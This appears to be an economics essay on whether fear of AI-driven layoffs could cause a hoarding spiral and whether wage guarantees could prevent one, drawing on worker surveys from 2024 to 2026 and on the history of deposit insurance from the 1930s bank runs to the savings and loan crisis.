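| Share of the team AI can replace | Payroll saved | What firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | all keep their teams |
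| 60% | 60 | all keep their teams or all automate |
| 70% | 70 | all automate |

In this example, the middle case covers only shares from about 58 to 64 percent, because layoffs change sales by less than a tenth. The range is wider if local residents own the firms. Profits then stay in the region, but each automated firm sends more of its sales revenue to AI suppliers elsewhere, and local businesses lose that money. Flexible wages and quick re-employment narrow the range.

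Cheaper AI can also end the coordination problem by leading every firm to automate whatever the others do. If an automated firm's AI bill falls from 30 cents per dollar of sales to 29, the tipping point rises from a third of firms to 86 percent. At 28 cents, every firm automates. Because AI prices have been falling, a region might spend little time in the range where expectations matter, though this inference rests on invented numbers.

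### When expectations choose the outcome

Firms can reorganize only occasionally, so a firm deciding now has to guess its sales until its next chance to reorganize. Banerjee and Wang show that, from the same starting point and with the same technology, firms may all automate because they expect sales to shrink or all rebuild because they expect sales to grow.

Suppose each firm gets a chance to switch every two years on average, firms discount future profits at 5 percent a year, and switching is free. In the example, pessimism alone can start a wave of automation only once about 36 percent of firms have automated. If outside customers spent 260 instead of 270, pessimism alone could start one even while every firm still had its team. Moderately bad news is therefore enough to make a panic possible, as in Goldstein and Pauzner's model of bank runs. Switching costs narrow the range of situations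 in which firms' beliefs decide the outcome.

Banerjee and Wang show that the two outcomes move closer together when displaced workers quickly find new pay and spend it locally. This suggests that government support for laid-off workers would do the same, though they do not study it. Suppose the national government promises to replace 40 percent of lost pay, which comes to 24 per firm if every firm automates. Sales then cannot fall below 302, and at that level the extra margin from keeping a team, 60.4, exceeds the extra payroll of 60. Every firm therefore keeps its team whatever it expects the others to do, so no worker loses a job and the government pays nothing.

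Employers have to believe this guarantee, because it works through their sales forecasts. The money also has to come from outside the region, since taxing local people to pay for it would cut local spending. The guarantee fails if AI can replace 70 percent of a team. Even if the government replaced all the lost pay, sales would be 320 and the extra margin 64, less than the 70 saved by automating. The government would then be paying for a fundamental loss or, if the region would be better off with its teams, for the results of a harmful dominant strategy.

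Banerjee and Wang's own remedy is a transfer from automated firms to firms with teams. The payments always balance, so the government needs no money of its own. In the example, if only a fifth of firms have teams, having one costs a firm 0.8 in profit. The rule would charge each automated firm slightly more than 0.16 and pay each firm with a team slightly more than 0.64, which would make having a team more profitable than automating. If firms look only at current profits, the transfer can stop once a third of them have teams.

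Support has to last longer if firms look ahead. In the example, it would have to last until about 64 percent of firms had teams, or pessimism could undo the recovery. If outside customers spent only 260, the rule would have to be permanent. But it would collect nothing while every firm kept its team, much as deposit insurance pays nothing when depositors leave their money in the bank. Where automation is a dominant strategy, as in Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms keep their teams only under a permanent charge or subsidy.

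California and China already run schemes of this kind for electric cars. They require carmakers to earn credits by selling electric vehicles, and those that fall short buy credits from others. Banerjee and Wang report that carmakers in China paid one another 10.9 billion yuan for credits in 2021, and that Tesla sold 6.5 billion dollars' worth from 2023 to 2025. A regulator can count car sales, but would find it harder to establish whether a firm still has a "full team", because firms differ and jobs change.

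Rebuilding a lost team also costs money for recruitment and training. If those costs are high enough, leaving a half-automated region as it is can be the best option, even though the region would have been better off if every firm had kept its team. That is a reason to make any promise before the layoffs.

### Where the missing wages go

Critics doubt the link both papers rely on. American Action Forum's *AI and the Policy Apocalypse* argues that when AI replaces a worker, the job still gets done and somebody still receives the income, probably the firm's owners. The economist MacDonell, quoted by Finviz, appeals to Say's Law, the principle that production creates the income to buy what it produces. MacDonell says that income "must accrue to someone, who is likely to spend it."

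Falk and Tsoukalas allow for owners' spending. For each automated task, the industry loses *ℓ* in workers' spending and gets back whatever share of the saving *s* the owners spend there. In their example, the two balance only if owners spend half of every saving in the same industry. If *ℓ* is larger than *s*, owners could not make up the loss even by spending everything. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that 2.25 trillion dollars of stock-market gains in 2025 would add about 63 billion to consumer spending, or less than 3 cents per dollar, which suggests that owners spend far less than half. But people may spend more of a dividend than of a rise in share prices.

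Owners may invest what they do not consume, which also creates demand. Falk and Tsoukalas mention that building data centers and power plants creates skilled jobs, some better paid than the jobs AI removes. But their model covers a single period and has no investment, so it cannot show whether such spending would be enough.

In Banerjee and Wang's model, the region loses money to distant owners as profits or to AI suppliers as fees. That is plausible for one town, but money cannot leave the world as a whole, and a country that is home to the AI suppliers receives the fees that its other regions lose. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about particular places than about a worldwide slump.

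Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, rules out a shortage of demand by letting prices adjust freely. Automation can still raise or lower household consumption, depending on how much it adds to productivity, whether workers can retrain and who owns the gains. Using American data on AI adoption, investment and share ownership, Bayraktar places the United States close to the boundary between a rise and a fall. This placement is rough because several of the model's key values are assumed rather than estimated.

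The American Action Forum's argument matters for a guarantee even if owners spend little, because governments could still tax their income. Governments that rely on payroll taxes would have to shift toward taxing profits. A small country whose firms buy AI from abroad would find it harder to tax that income.

### Falling prices and the central bank

Another objection is that cheaper production means cheaper goods. Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, considers two cases in Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*. If AI suppliers compete hard, businesses pay little for AI, cut their prices and expand, which creates jobs elsewhere and lets workers' savings buy more. If a few suppliers dominate, they keep the gains, and displaced office workers crowd into other jobs and push down pay there. Rajan thinks current trends favor the competitive case.

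Neither paper fully answers this. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, when AI raises output, prices fall in proportion and total sales in money stay the same, so lower prices don't protect firms' revenue. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that their measure misses the gain to people who can buy more with each dollar. But they assume that cheaper goods don't draw in the extra spending that would create Rajan's new jobs. Banerjee and Wang assume that a firm charges the same price for a given quality whether or not it automates, so customers get none of the cost savings.

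Neither model has a central bank that cuts interest rates when demand falls. If rate cuts could replace all the lost sales, one firm's layoffs would no longer hurt other firms, and lost demand would no longer be a reason to tax automation. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) studies how far a central bank could do this. In its model, workers spend everything they earn, while rich owners save much of their income because they like to accumulate wealth. When AI shifts income from workers to owners, spending falls, firms expect weak sales and invest less, and output can drop even though productivity has risen.

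If the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, the same technology produces a boom. Firms invest heavily to use the AI, and workers later consume more because total output grows by more than their share of it shrinks. Two things stand in the way:

- **Inflation comes first.** Firms now want fewer workers, so wages have to fall relative to prices to keep everyone employed. Pay in money terms is slow to fall, which means that prices must rise, and the central bank has to choose between inflation and jobs.
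- **Interest rates may later reach zero.** Weak spending by workers lowers the rate needed for full employment. If that rate drops below zero, the bank cannot follow it, and the slump returns.

MacDonell thinks the United States is far from that limit and the Federal Reserve has room to cut interest rates. A single region in the position Banerjee and Wang describe has less protection, because it shares its interest rate with the rest of the country.

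Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump. To help the central bank, they recommend employment subsidies or labor tax cuts, which lower the cost of keeping a worker and so hold down prices while supporting pay. A guarantee to people who have lost their jobs supports spending but does not make workers cheaper to employ. Rajan warns that an overly generous guarantee could make them more expensive, because employers would have to offer more to fill the many jobs that still need people.

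## What workers who fear AI have done with their money, 2024 to 2026

A guarantee can stop hoarding only if people are hoarding or about to start. Up to the end of 2026, there is little sign of either among American workers. Many expect AI to destroy jobs and some fear for their own, but fearful workers are more likely than others to say they will save less. The best evidence on this comes from one small survey, which leaves room for doubt.

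### What worried workers plan to save

The New York Fed polls about 1,300 heads of household each month for its Survey of Consumer Expectations. In December 2024 and December 2025 the survey included extra questions about AI and saving, and researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston published two briefs on the answers in 2026.

Anat Bracha, Rees Hagler and Jenny Tang found in the first brief that the share of workers worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5 percent to just over 10 percent in a year, according to the Boston Fed's *Worker survey*, which summarizes both briefs. Worry increased in nearly all industries, age groups and levels of education. A far larger share, 60 percent, expected AI to bring layoffs or a smaller workforce to their industry. Most people who expect job losses in their industry therefore do not expect to lose their own job, and households save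 against their own risk.

In the second brief, *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations*, Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026) report that 11 percent of workers in 2024 expected to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year, and 21 percent in 2025. In both years, workers who feared AI were more likely to expect this. After adjusting for income, age, recent saving and other differences, the gap was about 8 percentage points. The theory of precautionary saving predicts instead that people who are worried about their future income will save more.

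Fear of AI explains very little of the rise from 11 to 21 percent in the share of workers who expect to save less. The share of workers who worry about AI grew by about 5 points. If worry makes a person 8 points more likely to expect to save less, that growth adds only 0.4 points to the total. Workers with no fear of AI were 10 points more likely to expect to save less in 2025 than in 2024, while worried workers were about as likely to in both years. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank from about 15 points to about 5 as worry spread.

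High prices explain much more than worries about AI do. In 2025, 41 percent of workers said they could not have afforded the same goods and services as the year before. Of these, 35 percent expected to save a smaller share of their pay, compared with 11 percent of other workers and 11 percent of all workers in 2024. When Chapleau and colleagues accounted for this, the effect of AI worries became slightly smaller and less certain. Being able to afford less had about twice as large an effect. The two problems also reinforced each other, and workers who had both were the most likely to expect to save less.

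Chapleau and colleagues suggest that worried workers may already be short of money or expect to be soon. Building up savings takes spare income and time, and a worker who expects to lose a job next month plans to live on savings rather than add to them. Higher earners were less likely to expect their saving to fall, which fits this explanation. But worried workers were better educated on average than other workers, which fits less well because educated people usually earn more.

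The question also misses a good deal:

- It asked only whether people expected to save a *smaller* share. Someone planning to save much more gave the same answer as someone planning no change, so some worried workers may be hoarding while others run down their savings.
- The brief defines the saving rate as income that people save "rather than invest or spend". A frightened worker who moves money into shares would count as saving less.
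- Saving less does not have to mean spending more. A household that earns 100 and saves 10 may lose a tenth of its pay, cut its spending from 90 to 85 and save 5. Its saving rate has fallen, but so have its purchases, and lower purchases are what feed a demand spiral.

These are also plans, which nobody has compared with what the same people did later. The worried groups were small too. Even if all 1,300 household heads had jobs, they would have included only about 130 worried workers in 2025 and 65 in 2024.

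If the brief is right about financial strain, a guarantee would prevent little hoarding among these workers, but they would need it more after a layoff. In the example of the hundred households, a jobless family with no savings lost three times as much as one that had saved.

### A one-in-five chance of losing work to AI

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 Americans in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. They asked all workers about job loss only in the last wave. In earlier waves, they either asked only people who used AI at work or left the question out. Workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent on average. The average was 25 percent for those who used AI at work and 18 percent for those who did not.

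Few people gave estimates near the average. Among workers who did not use AI on the job, 53 percent put the risk below 5 percent. Among those who did, 40 percent put it below 5 percent and a tenth put it above 50 percent. This spread helps reconcile the average with the Boston Fed's finding that only about one worker in ten was worried.

In the example of the hundred households, which uses invented numbers, a buffer is worth building once the risk of losing work passes 12.5 percent. If workers took literally their own estimate of a 20 percent risk of losing work to AI within two years, and could afford to act on it, many would be hoarding. They may not take it that literally. In 2024 Americans in the New York Fed's survey saw a 13 percent chance of losing their job for any reason within a year. A 20 percent risk over two years is about 10.6 percent a year, which would leave only about 2 points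 for all causes other than AI. People may well give a higher number when a question names the danger. Hartley and colleagues write that fear of AI rivals workers' fear of job loss from all causes, but they compare a two-year figure with one-year figures.

Workers who used AI more were more afraid. Among workers of similar age, education and occupation, ten extra hours of AI use a week went with a risk estimate 3.2 points higher. People who used it for programming or technology design tended to be more afraid than people who used it for writing. Hartley and colleagues conclude that workers learn how much of their job AI can do by using it. In the Boston Fed's survey, workers who neither agreed nor disagreed that AI had made them more productive were the most worried, perhaps because they were getting little benefit from it.

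So far the losses these workers fear have not appeared in the data. Hartley and colleagues compared occupations with more and less exposure to AI, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For every ten-point increase in the AI use predicted from an occupation's tasks, job postings fell by 2.7 percent relative to other occupations. The monthly chance of moving from work to unemployment rose by 0.14 percentage points, from a base of about 1.1 percent. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero.

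Hartley and colleagues say that this rules out anything close to large-scale displacement. That is a little strong, because their range for unemployment includes increases of up to 0.37 percentage points a month, or more than 4 workers in a hundred over a year. When they used a different measure of exposure, which the AI company Anthropic built from use of its models, job postings fell by a statistically significant 11 percent. They give that result less weight because firms already under pressure to cut costs may adopt AI most. Their postings data also end in February 2025, before much of the growth in AI use.

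*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) tested how many job losses could have gone undetected in studies that found no effect. Workers report that AI saves them between 1.4 and 2.2 percent of their hours. Neither of the two main employment comparisons that Meng and Chen re-ran could rule out that employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts, so the data could hide job losses of up to roughly 2 percent. That is still far below the workers' 20 percent, but they were forecasting the next two years, and AI has improved quickly since the period these studies cover. Hartley and colleagues say they cannot tell whether workers are foreseeing real losses or misreading their own experience. If the workers are right, a guarantee would have to pay for real losses.

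### What happens when researchers raise the fear

Surveys cannot show whether fear changes behavior, because fearful people differ from others in many ways. An experiment can, if it frightens some people at random. Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI*, a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, ran one in the United States and Japan in May and June 2024. They told one group of full-time workers that AI could replace 14 percent of current jobs and another group that it could replace 47 percent. (The original studies estimated how many jobs were *exposed* to automation, and the researchers changed the word to "replaced" to make it clearer.)

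Being given the higher number raised Americans' ten-year forecasts by only about 2 points on average, by the paper's estimates, although the two numbers were 33 points apart. Nearly half did not change their forecast at all. Americans who came to expect more replacement also expected weaker short-term demand for their own kind of work, particularly if they were well educated. In Japan, the same change in beliefs made people expect higher inflation and become more willing to use AI at work.

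Aoki and colleagues asked about inflation, investment, growth, wages, skills, demand for labor and plans to use AI. They did not ask about saving or spending, so their experiment cannot show whether fear of AI leads to hoarding. They also asked what share of jobs AI would replace in society, not how likely people were to lose their own. Even with the right questions, an online survey experiment would miss part of a panic, because participants learn a number in private, unlike the readers of Diamond's newspaper story.

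UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a similar test that Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Some participants read that AI able to threaten a wide range of jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and others read no date. Only those given 2060 became significantly more worried about losing work, perhaps because that forecast seemed more believable. Support for retraining or a universal basic income hardly changed. Forecasts alone did little to alarm people in early 2024, but they may have a larger effect now that AI can do much more.

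### Saving, spending and jobs in late 2026

The official figures do not look like a panic either. Households saved 4.1 percent of their after-tax income in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026), up from about 3.6 percent in September, a rate implied by the dollar amounts in the release. The increase does not look like hoarding, because spending rose too. After-tax income rose by 200 billion dollars at an annual rate, and households spent about a third of that.

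Consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, was flat in October after a strong summer. TD Bank's *U.S. Consumer Spending Cools in September as Inflation Bites* (2026) puts third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.8 percent, the same as in the second quarter. The bank's economists attribute the growth to household wealth and a resilient job market, and the slowdown to high energy prices. Retail sales rose 0.2 percent in October, a weak result which ABC News' *Shoppers slowed spending in October with high prices leading to caution* (2026) attributes to high prices and economic uncertainty, not to AI.

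Many economists think the rising stock market is propping up spending. If so, shareholders' extra spending may be hiding cutbacks by frightened workers. The size of the effect is uncertain. The Council on Foreign Relations' estimate of 63 billion dollars in extra spending from the gains of 2025 is about 0.3 percent of a year's consumer spending, too little to explain much of a 3.8 percent growth rate. Either wealth matters more than the estimate implies or something else is keeping households spending. A fall in share prices would be risky either way, because Heathcote and Perri's model implies that people with less wealth react more strongly to the fear of unemployment.

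Some hoarding could also go unnoticed in the national totals. If the tenth of workers who fear for their jobs each saved an extra 5 percent of their income, the national saving rate would rise by at most half a percentage point, no more than it moved between September and October.

The job market is harder to read. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the rate fell because about 178,000 people left the workforce. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thinks the economy is near full employment and has run out of people to hire. Wage growth is evidence against that view, because employers short of workers usually have to pay more, but wages rose by 3 percent over the year while prices rose by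 3.7 percent.

In October, Americans saw, on average, a 45.3 percent chance that unemployment would be higher in a year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Households Put 45.3% Odds on Rising Unemployment, Highest Since April 2020* (2026). But Derby (2026), in *NY Fed survey finds Americans more worried over future jobless levels*, notes that the risk people saw to their own jobs had risen but was still relatively low. They had also become more confident of finding new work if they lost their jobs.

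### Signs that a panic was starting

A panic would require people to fear for their own jobs and cut spending they could still afford. No single figure measures both, so several would have to move together to show a panic.

| Reading | Latest figure | What would suggest a panic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk people see to their own job | Up in October, still relatively low (Derby) | A sharp rise before layoffs increase |
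| Saving rate | 4.1 percent in October (BEA) | A rise over several months because spending falls, not because income jumps |
| Consumer spending after inflation | Flat in October (BEA) | Several months of decline while real incomes hold up |
| Saving plans of workers who fear AI | 8 points more likely than others to expect to save less (Chapleau and colleagues) | Worried workers become more likely than others to plan to save more |
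| Jobs in businesses that sell to households | Leisure and hospitality down 31,000 and retail down 6,000 in November (Rainey) | Losses that last for months, in work that AI cannot do |

The last row helps to separate a demand spiral from direct replacement. If AI were only taking over tasks, programmers and office staff should lose work first, but if frightened people also stopped going out, waiters would lose work too. November's losses in hotels, restaurants and shops fit a demand spiral, but they cover one month, and high prices would also keep customers away.

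Even if every measure in the table worsened, workers might be foreseeing layoffs rather than causing them. A guarantee would encourage people to keep spending in either case, so a recovery in spending after the announcement would not show which was true. Later layoffs would be better evidence, because few people would ever claim the money if the fear had been pure panic, while workers who had lost their jobs to AI would claim it however calm everyone else was.

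## United States deposit insurance after the bank runs of 1930 to 1933

After the United States began insuring bank deposits on January 1, 1934, few depositors had to make claims. Nine insured banks failed that year, compared with about 4,000 banks in 1933. But the runs had stopped nine months before insurance began, after the government kept thousands of weak banks closed and backed the others. The small number of claims therefore does not show that the runs were pure panic and that the guarantee ended them, though it is what one would expect if that were true.

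### From 4,000 failures to nine

In the 1920s more than 600 American banks failed each year, most of them small and rural, and few people outside farming areas worried about it. Late in 1930 a wave of failures led depositors across the country to turn their deposits into cash. Banks called in loans and sold assets to pay them, which pushed down the value of the assets that other banks held. The Federal Reserve did little to help, partly because its officials blamed the failures on bad management. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or FDIC, the agency that Congress set up to insure deposits, gives these figures for the banks that closed:

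| Year | Banks that suspended business |
|---|---|
| 1930 | 1,350 |
| 1931 | 2,293 |
| 1932 | 1,453 |
| 1933 | 4,000 |
| 1934 | 61 (9 insured, 52 uninsured) |

The insurance at first covered each depositor up to $2,500, and from July 1934 up to $5,000. Deposits grew by 22 percent in 1934, recovering about half of what banks had lost in the previous three years. The FDIC calls the scheme an "immediate success". Bank failures stayed rare, with Time magazine counting 26 in 1935, 68 in 1936 and 76 in 1937.

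The drop from 4,000 to nine makes insurance look more effective than it was, because nearly all of the 4,000 were banks that closed in the crisis of early 1933 and never reopened, while the nine were failures among banks that had passed an examination. By the end of 1933, the FDIC had approved 83 percent of the 7,834 banks outside the Federal Reserve System that applied for insurance and rejected 12 percent.

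Roughly 1,400 commercial banks stayed outside the scheme at the start, and about one in 28 of them failed in 1934, against one in 1,470 insured banks. Some of that gap must exist because the FDIC turned away banks it thought unsound. Even so, most of the uninsured banks survived the year, so the panic had died down for them too.

### The run that ended before insurance began

On February 14, 1933, the governor of Michigan closed every bank in the state to save one in Detroit. The closure frightened depositors elsewhere, and by March 4 every state had shut its banks or restricted them. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber 2009) shows that cash held by the public rose from $5.47 billion to $7.25 billion between February 8 and March 8.

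President Franklin Roosevelt took office on March 4 and closed all the country's banks from March 6, in what was known as the bank holiday. Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act on March 9. On March 12 Roosevelt told radio listeners that only sound banks would reopen, and when the first ones did the next day, people queued to put their money back. Two-thirds of the cash had returned by the end of the month. In Silber's weekly figures, the public held slightly less cash on June 14 than before the Michigan closure. Roosevelt signed the law that created deposit insurance two days later.

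Perhaps people trusted the inspections. More than 4,200 banks, with deposits of nearly $4 billion, were still closed in mid-April. Their closure should have eased the worry that Calomiris and Gorton consider central to earlier panics, that some banks were bad and nobody could tell which. But officials had about a week to judge thousands of banks, and the historian Barrie Wigmore, whom Silber quotes, found that they had no standards for deciding which should reopen.

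Silber's explanation is that the Emergency Banking Act implicitly guaranteed every deposit in the reopened banks. The Act let the Federal Reserve lend new currency, not backed by gold, against any of a bank's assets, so a reopened bank could meet a run without selling its loans in a hurry. The regional Reserve Banks, which were owned by their member banks and feared losses, could still have refused to lend against risky assets. On March 11 the Treasury sent them a telegram in which Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover any losses. Directors of the New York Reserve Bank had already recorded that the Reserve Banks would "become in effect guarantors of the deposits of the reopened banks".

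It is harder to show that depositors knew of this guarantee. They had not seen the telegram, and most did not read the newspapers that reported bankers' talk of a "moral" guarantee. Roosevelt had told reporters off the record on March 8 that "the government isn't going to guarantee any banks", according to George Selgin's history for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Silber answers that the administration set out to convince bankers and business leaders first, and the public through them.

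Silber's other evidence is that share prices rose by more than 15 percent on March 15, when the stock exchange reopened, though newspapers also attributed the rise to Roosevelt's plans to cut federal spending. The returning cash is better evidence that people trusted the reopened banks, but it doesn't show whether they trusted the guarantee, the inspections or the president himself. The guarantee cost little. Officials had arranged for $2 billion of the new currency, and within days bankers were saying that they would need only a small part of it.

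### What insurance added

Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), nevertheless credited deposit insurance with the later stability. Silber quotes their view that it was the most important structural change to result from the 1933 panic. In their account, panics began or became much worse when people lost confidence that banks could turn deposits into cash. Insurance removes that worry, so one bank's failure gives depositors no reason to withdraw their money from another.

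Silber objects that Friedman and Schwartz overlooked the unlimited guarantee of March 1933 and did not distinguish it from the FDIC's capped guarantee. Because of the cap, a depositor with $50,000 in the bank in 1934 still had reason to run.

The two guarantees seem to have served different purposes. The March guarantee stopped a run that was under way, but it rested on emergency powers and a moral obligation that a later government could have dropped. Selgin calls such measures stopgaps. Cash holdings partly support this, because in June 1933 Americans still held about $1.2 billion more cash than in March 1930. They had redeposited what they withdrew that spring, but not what they had hoarded earlier.

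The FDIC credited the low number of bank failures in 1934 to loans and capital from other government agencies, the closure of weak banks in 1933 and the economic recovery, and it warned that the low rate would not last. Those factors explain less about the decades that followed. Selgin reports that the total number of insured banks that failed from 1933 to 1982 was not much greater than the number of banks that failed in an average year of the 1920s. Supervision and limits on competition also helped, so this record doesn't prove Friedman and Schwartz right, but it is the strongest evidence for their view.

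Britain and Canada had no deposit insurance in the 1930s, yet neither had a banking crisis. Most American banks had a single office and lent to one town or county, so a bad harvest could ruin them. Selgin argues that the United States could have let banks open branches nationwide instead of insuring deposits, and that Henry Steagall, the congressman behind the insurance law, wanted insurance partly to protect small banks from that competition.

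### The state funds that could not pay

Eight states had already tried to insure deposits. Between 1908 and 1917, Oklahoma, Kansas, Nebraska, Texas, Mississippi, North and South Dakota, and Washington set up funds that the banks paid for. According to the FDIC's history of the schemes, no state explicitly guaranteed the deposits. Depositors therefore relied on the money in their state's fund, which several states aimed to build up to between 1.5 and 3 percent of deposits.

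The state insurance funds could have covered a few bank failures. But these were farming states, and when crop prices collapsed after the First World War, loans went bad at hundreds of banks at once. Washington's fund closed in 1921, and none of the funds remained by early 1930. Texas paid every claim, but most of its banks then left the scheme and its fund became insolvent. In the other states, up to 70 percent of insured deposits were never repaid.

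The funds also helped cause the losses. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) found that when wartime demand pushed up farm prices, insured banks took on more risk and competed hard for the deposits of uninsured banks nearby. National banks, which had federal charters, could not join the state schemes, so many towns had both insured and uninsured banks. According to Calomiris and Jaremski's summary for the Cato Institute, deposits flowed fastest into insured banks in the counties where the rise in prices mattered most, and the banks lent most of the money out. When prices fell, the insured banks did especially badly.

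Calomiris and Jaremski conclude that insurance removed a discipline that depositors had been imposing on banks. This is evidence against the experts, mentioned in DiVito's testimony, who doubt that uninsured depositors watch their banks. It also shows that depositors can trust a guarantee that cannot be honored. Farm-state depositors trusted the insurance funds enough to stop watching their banks. The resulting moral hazard made the banks reckless, and the funds could not pay when the loans failed.

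Roosevelt had the state funds in mind when he opposed federal deposit insurance. In a 1932 letter he predicted that it would lead to "laxity in bank management" and drain the Treasury, and he threatened to veto the 1933 bill over it. But the federal scheme differed from the state funds in several ways, as the first *Annual Report of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (1935) and the scheme's later history show.

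| | State funds | Federal insurance in 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| If the fund ran out | In most states, depositors got certificates and waited | The Treasury had a legal duty to make up the difference |
| Starting money | Mostly charges on the banks | $150 million from the Treasury and $139 million from the Reserve Banks, plus charges on banks |
| Spread of risk | One state and its main crops | 13,201 banks across the country |
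| Payment | Cash if the fund had it, and in two states only after the sale of the bank's assets | First payments an average of 7 days after a receiver took over |
| Supervision | Usually two examinations a year, often lax, and corrupt in Oklahoma after 1919 | An examination before a bank could join, and others during the year |

The federal deposit insurance fund has been small relative to deposits. Time reported in the late 1930s that the FDIC could raise at most about $1.25 billion against some $20 billion of deposits, and that its chairman, Leo Crowley, declined to say whether this would be enough in a crisis like that of 1933. By 2016 the fund held $75 billion against about $7 trillion, or just over 1 percent, according to Calomiris and Jaremski. Depositors who trust a fund that small must be counting on the government behind it, so the fund's size is not what set the federal scheme apart.

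A government guarantee was not always necessary. Before the Civil War, insurance schemes in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa made each member bank liable without limit for the others, so the banks monitored one another and closed unsound ones early. Selgin, following earlier work by Calomiris, contrasts them with the failed schemes of New York, Vermont and Michigan, whose members had less reason to monitor one another. Iowa's banks, however, were lucky to operate in good economic years.

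The FDIC's early payment record was good, but the sums were small and it had not yet had to pay during a panic. The nine failed banks had 15,518 depositors, and the insurance fully protected all but 14 of them. By the end of 1934 the agency had paid out $861,000, and it expected to recover about three-fifths of its total bill from the banks' assets.

The way the government gave help also mattered. In 1932 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency, lent money to thousands of struggling banks. After Congress ordered it to publish their names, depositors took a bank's listing as a sign of weakness and ran on it, and many banks stopped asking for loans. By contrast, from October 1934 the FDIC required every insured bank to display a sign at each deposit window, so customers could see that their money was safe and that everyone else in the queue knew it too.

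Federal rules also limited the interest that banks could pay, which made it harder for a reckless bank to attract deposits with high rates. The state schemes had failed even though they refused to cover deposits that paid too much interest, so such limits were not enough without supervision and a backer. Congress loosened the federal rules in the early 1980s, shortly before the savings and loan industry collapsed.

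### Insured depositors who ran anyway

American depositors left few records of why they trusted the FDIC. Better evidence on individual decisions comes from India, where *Understanding Bank Runs* (Iyer and Puri, 2012) uses minute-by-minute transaction records from a small cooperative bank. In March 2001 the largest cooperative bank in the state of Gujarat failed after lending heavily to stockbrokers. The small bank, in the same city, had lent nothing to stockbrokers and had almost no dealings with the failed bank, but it still suffered a run from March 13 to 15.

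India insured each depositor up to 100,000 rupees, about $2,500 at the time. Iyer and Puri counted customers with everyday accounts as runners if they withdrew more than three-quarters of their balance during those three days. Of 10,691 such customers, 307 ran. The study's figures imply that about 35 percent of the uninsured ran, compared with 2.5 percent of the insured, so the insurance helped. But because few customers had balances above the limit, 266 of the 307 runners were insured. Insurance made little difference among people with fixed-term deposits, as about 5.4 percent of the insured and 6.6 percent of the uninsured cashed in early.

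Insured depositors had a reason to run. When an Indian bank was close to failing, the central bank first froze its accounts and then decided whether to close the bank or merge it with another, and insurance claims took a long time. Meanwhile, depositors could usually make only one withdrawal, of 1,000 rupees (about $25). Insured depositors who ran from everyday accounts had an average of 22,904 rupees at stake, compared with 2,752 for those who stayed. Even with the guarantee, those who ran stood to lose access to nearly all of that money for an unknown time, even if they eventually got it back. By inference, a promise to replace lost wages would probably fail in the same way if the money came months after the rent was due, especially for the many households with little saved.

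Customers with older accounts were also less likely to run, as were those whose household had ever borrowed from the bank, even if the loan was long repaid. People who first borrowed after the crisis had behaved much like everyone else during it, which suggests that dealing with the bank, rather than being the kind of person who borrows, made depositors less likely to run. Depositors with no runners among their contacts had a 2.8 percent chance of running, and contact with a neighbor who had run raised it to about 6 percent.

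Iyer, Puri and Ryan (2016), in *A Tale of Two Runs*, studied a bank that went through two runs. Depositors who borrowed from the bank or worked there were less likely than others to run when it was in little danger, but more likely when it was in serious danger. They probably knew more about its condition, and a guarantee that covers real losses has to keep even well-informed depositors from running.

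When Iyer and Puri checked one, three and six months after the run on a small bank in Gujarat, no more than 11 percent of the depositors who ran had restored their old balances. In a survey of the bank's depositors, 85 percent said they would put withdrawn money into a government-owned bank, and deposits at those banks did rise. The same deposit insurance covered both kinds of bank, so these savers seem to have trusted government ownership more than the government's promise to repay them if a bank failed.

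## The limits of insurance: savings and loans, Northern Rock and Silicon Valley Bank

Federal deposit insurance ended most American bank runs, but in the 1980s it also let hundreds of insolvent savings and loans stay open, because insured depositors had no reason to withdraw their money. A government can limit that danger by insuring only part of people's savings, but depositors then still have a reason to run. Britain had only partial insurance in 2007, when savers queued outside Northern Rock to withdraw their money. The United States leaves large deposits uninsured, and in 2023 Silicon Valley Bank's customers brought it down in two days. In both cases, the government then protected all of the bank's depositors, beyond what the law had promised.

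### Lenders with nothing left to lose

Savings and loan associations used people's savings to make long-term, fixed-rate home mortgages. A separate federal insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), covered their depositors. When interest rates soared around 1980, the associations had to pay savers more than their old mortgages earned. By the end of 1982, 415 of them, with assets of $220 billion, were insolvent (they owed more than they owned), according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*.

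The owners of an insolvent lender have a strong reason to gamble. Suppose a lender owes its depositors 100 and has assets of 90. Its owners can put everything into a property scheme that is equally likely to return 1.30 or 0.50 for each unit invested. The scheme loses a tenth of the money on average, but the owners keep any surplus and the insurer covers any shortfall.

| What the lender does | Assets if the scheme succeeds | Assets if it fails | Owners' average gain | Insurer's average loss |
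|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes now | 90 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Gambles the 90 | 117 | 45 | 8.5 | 27.5 |
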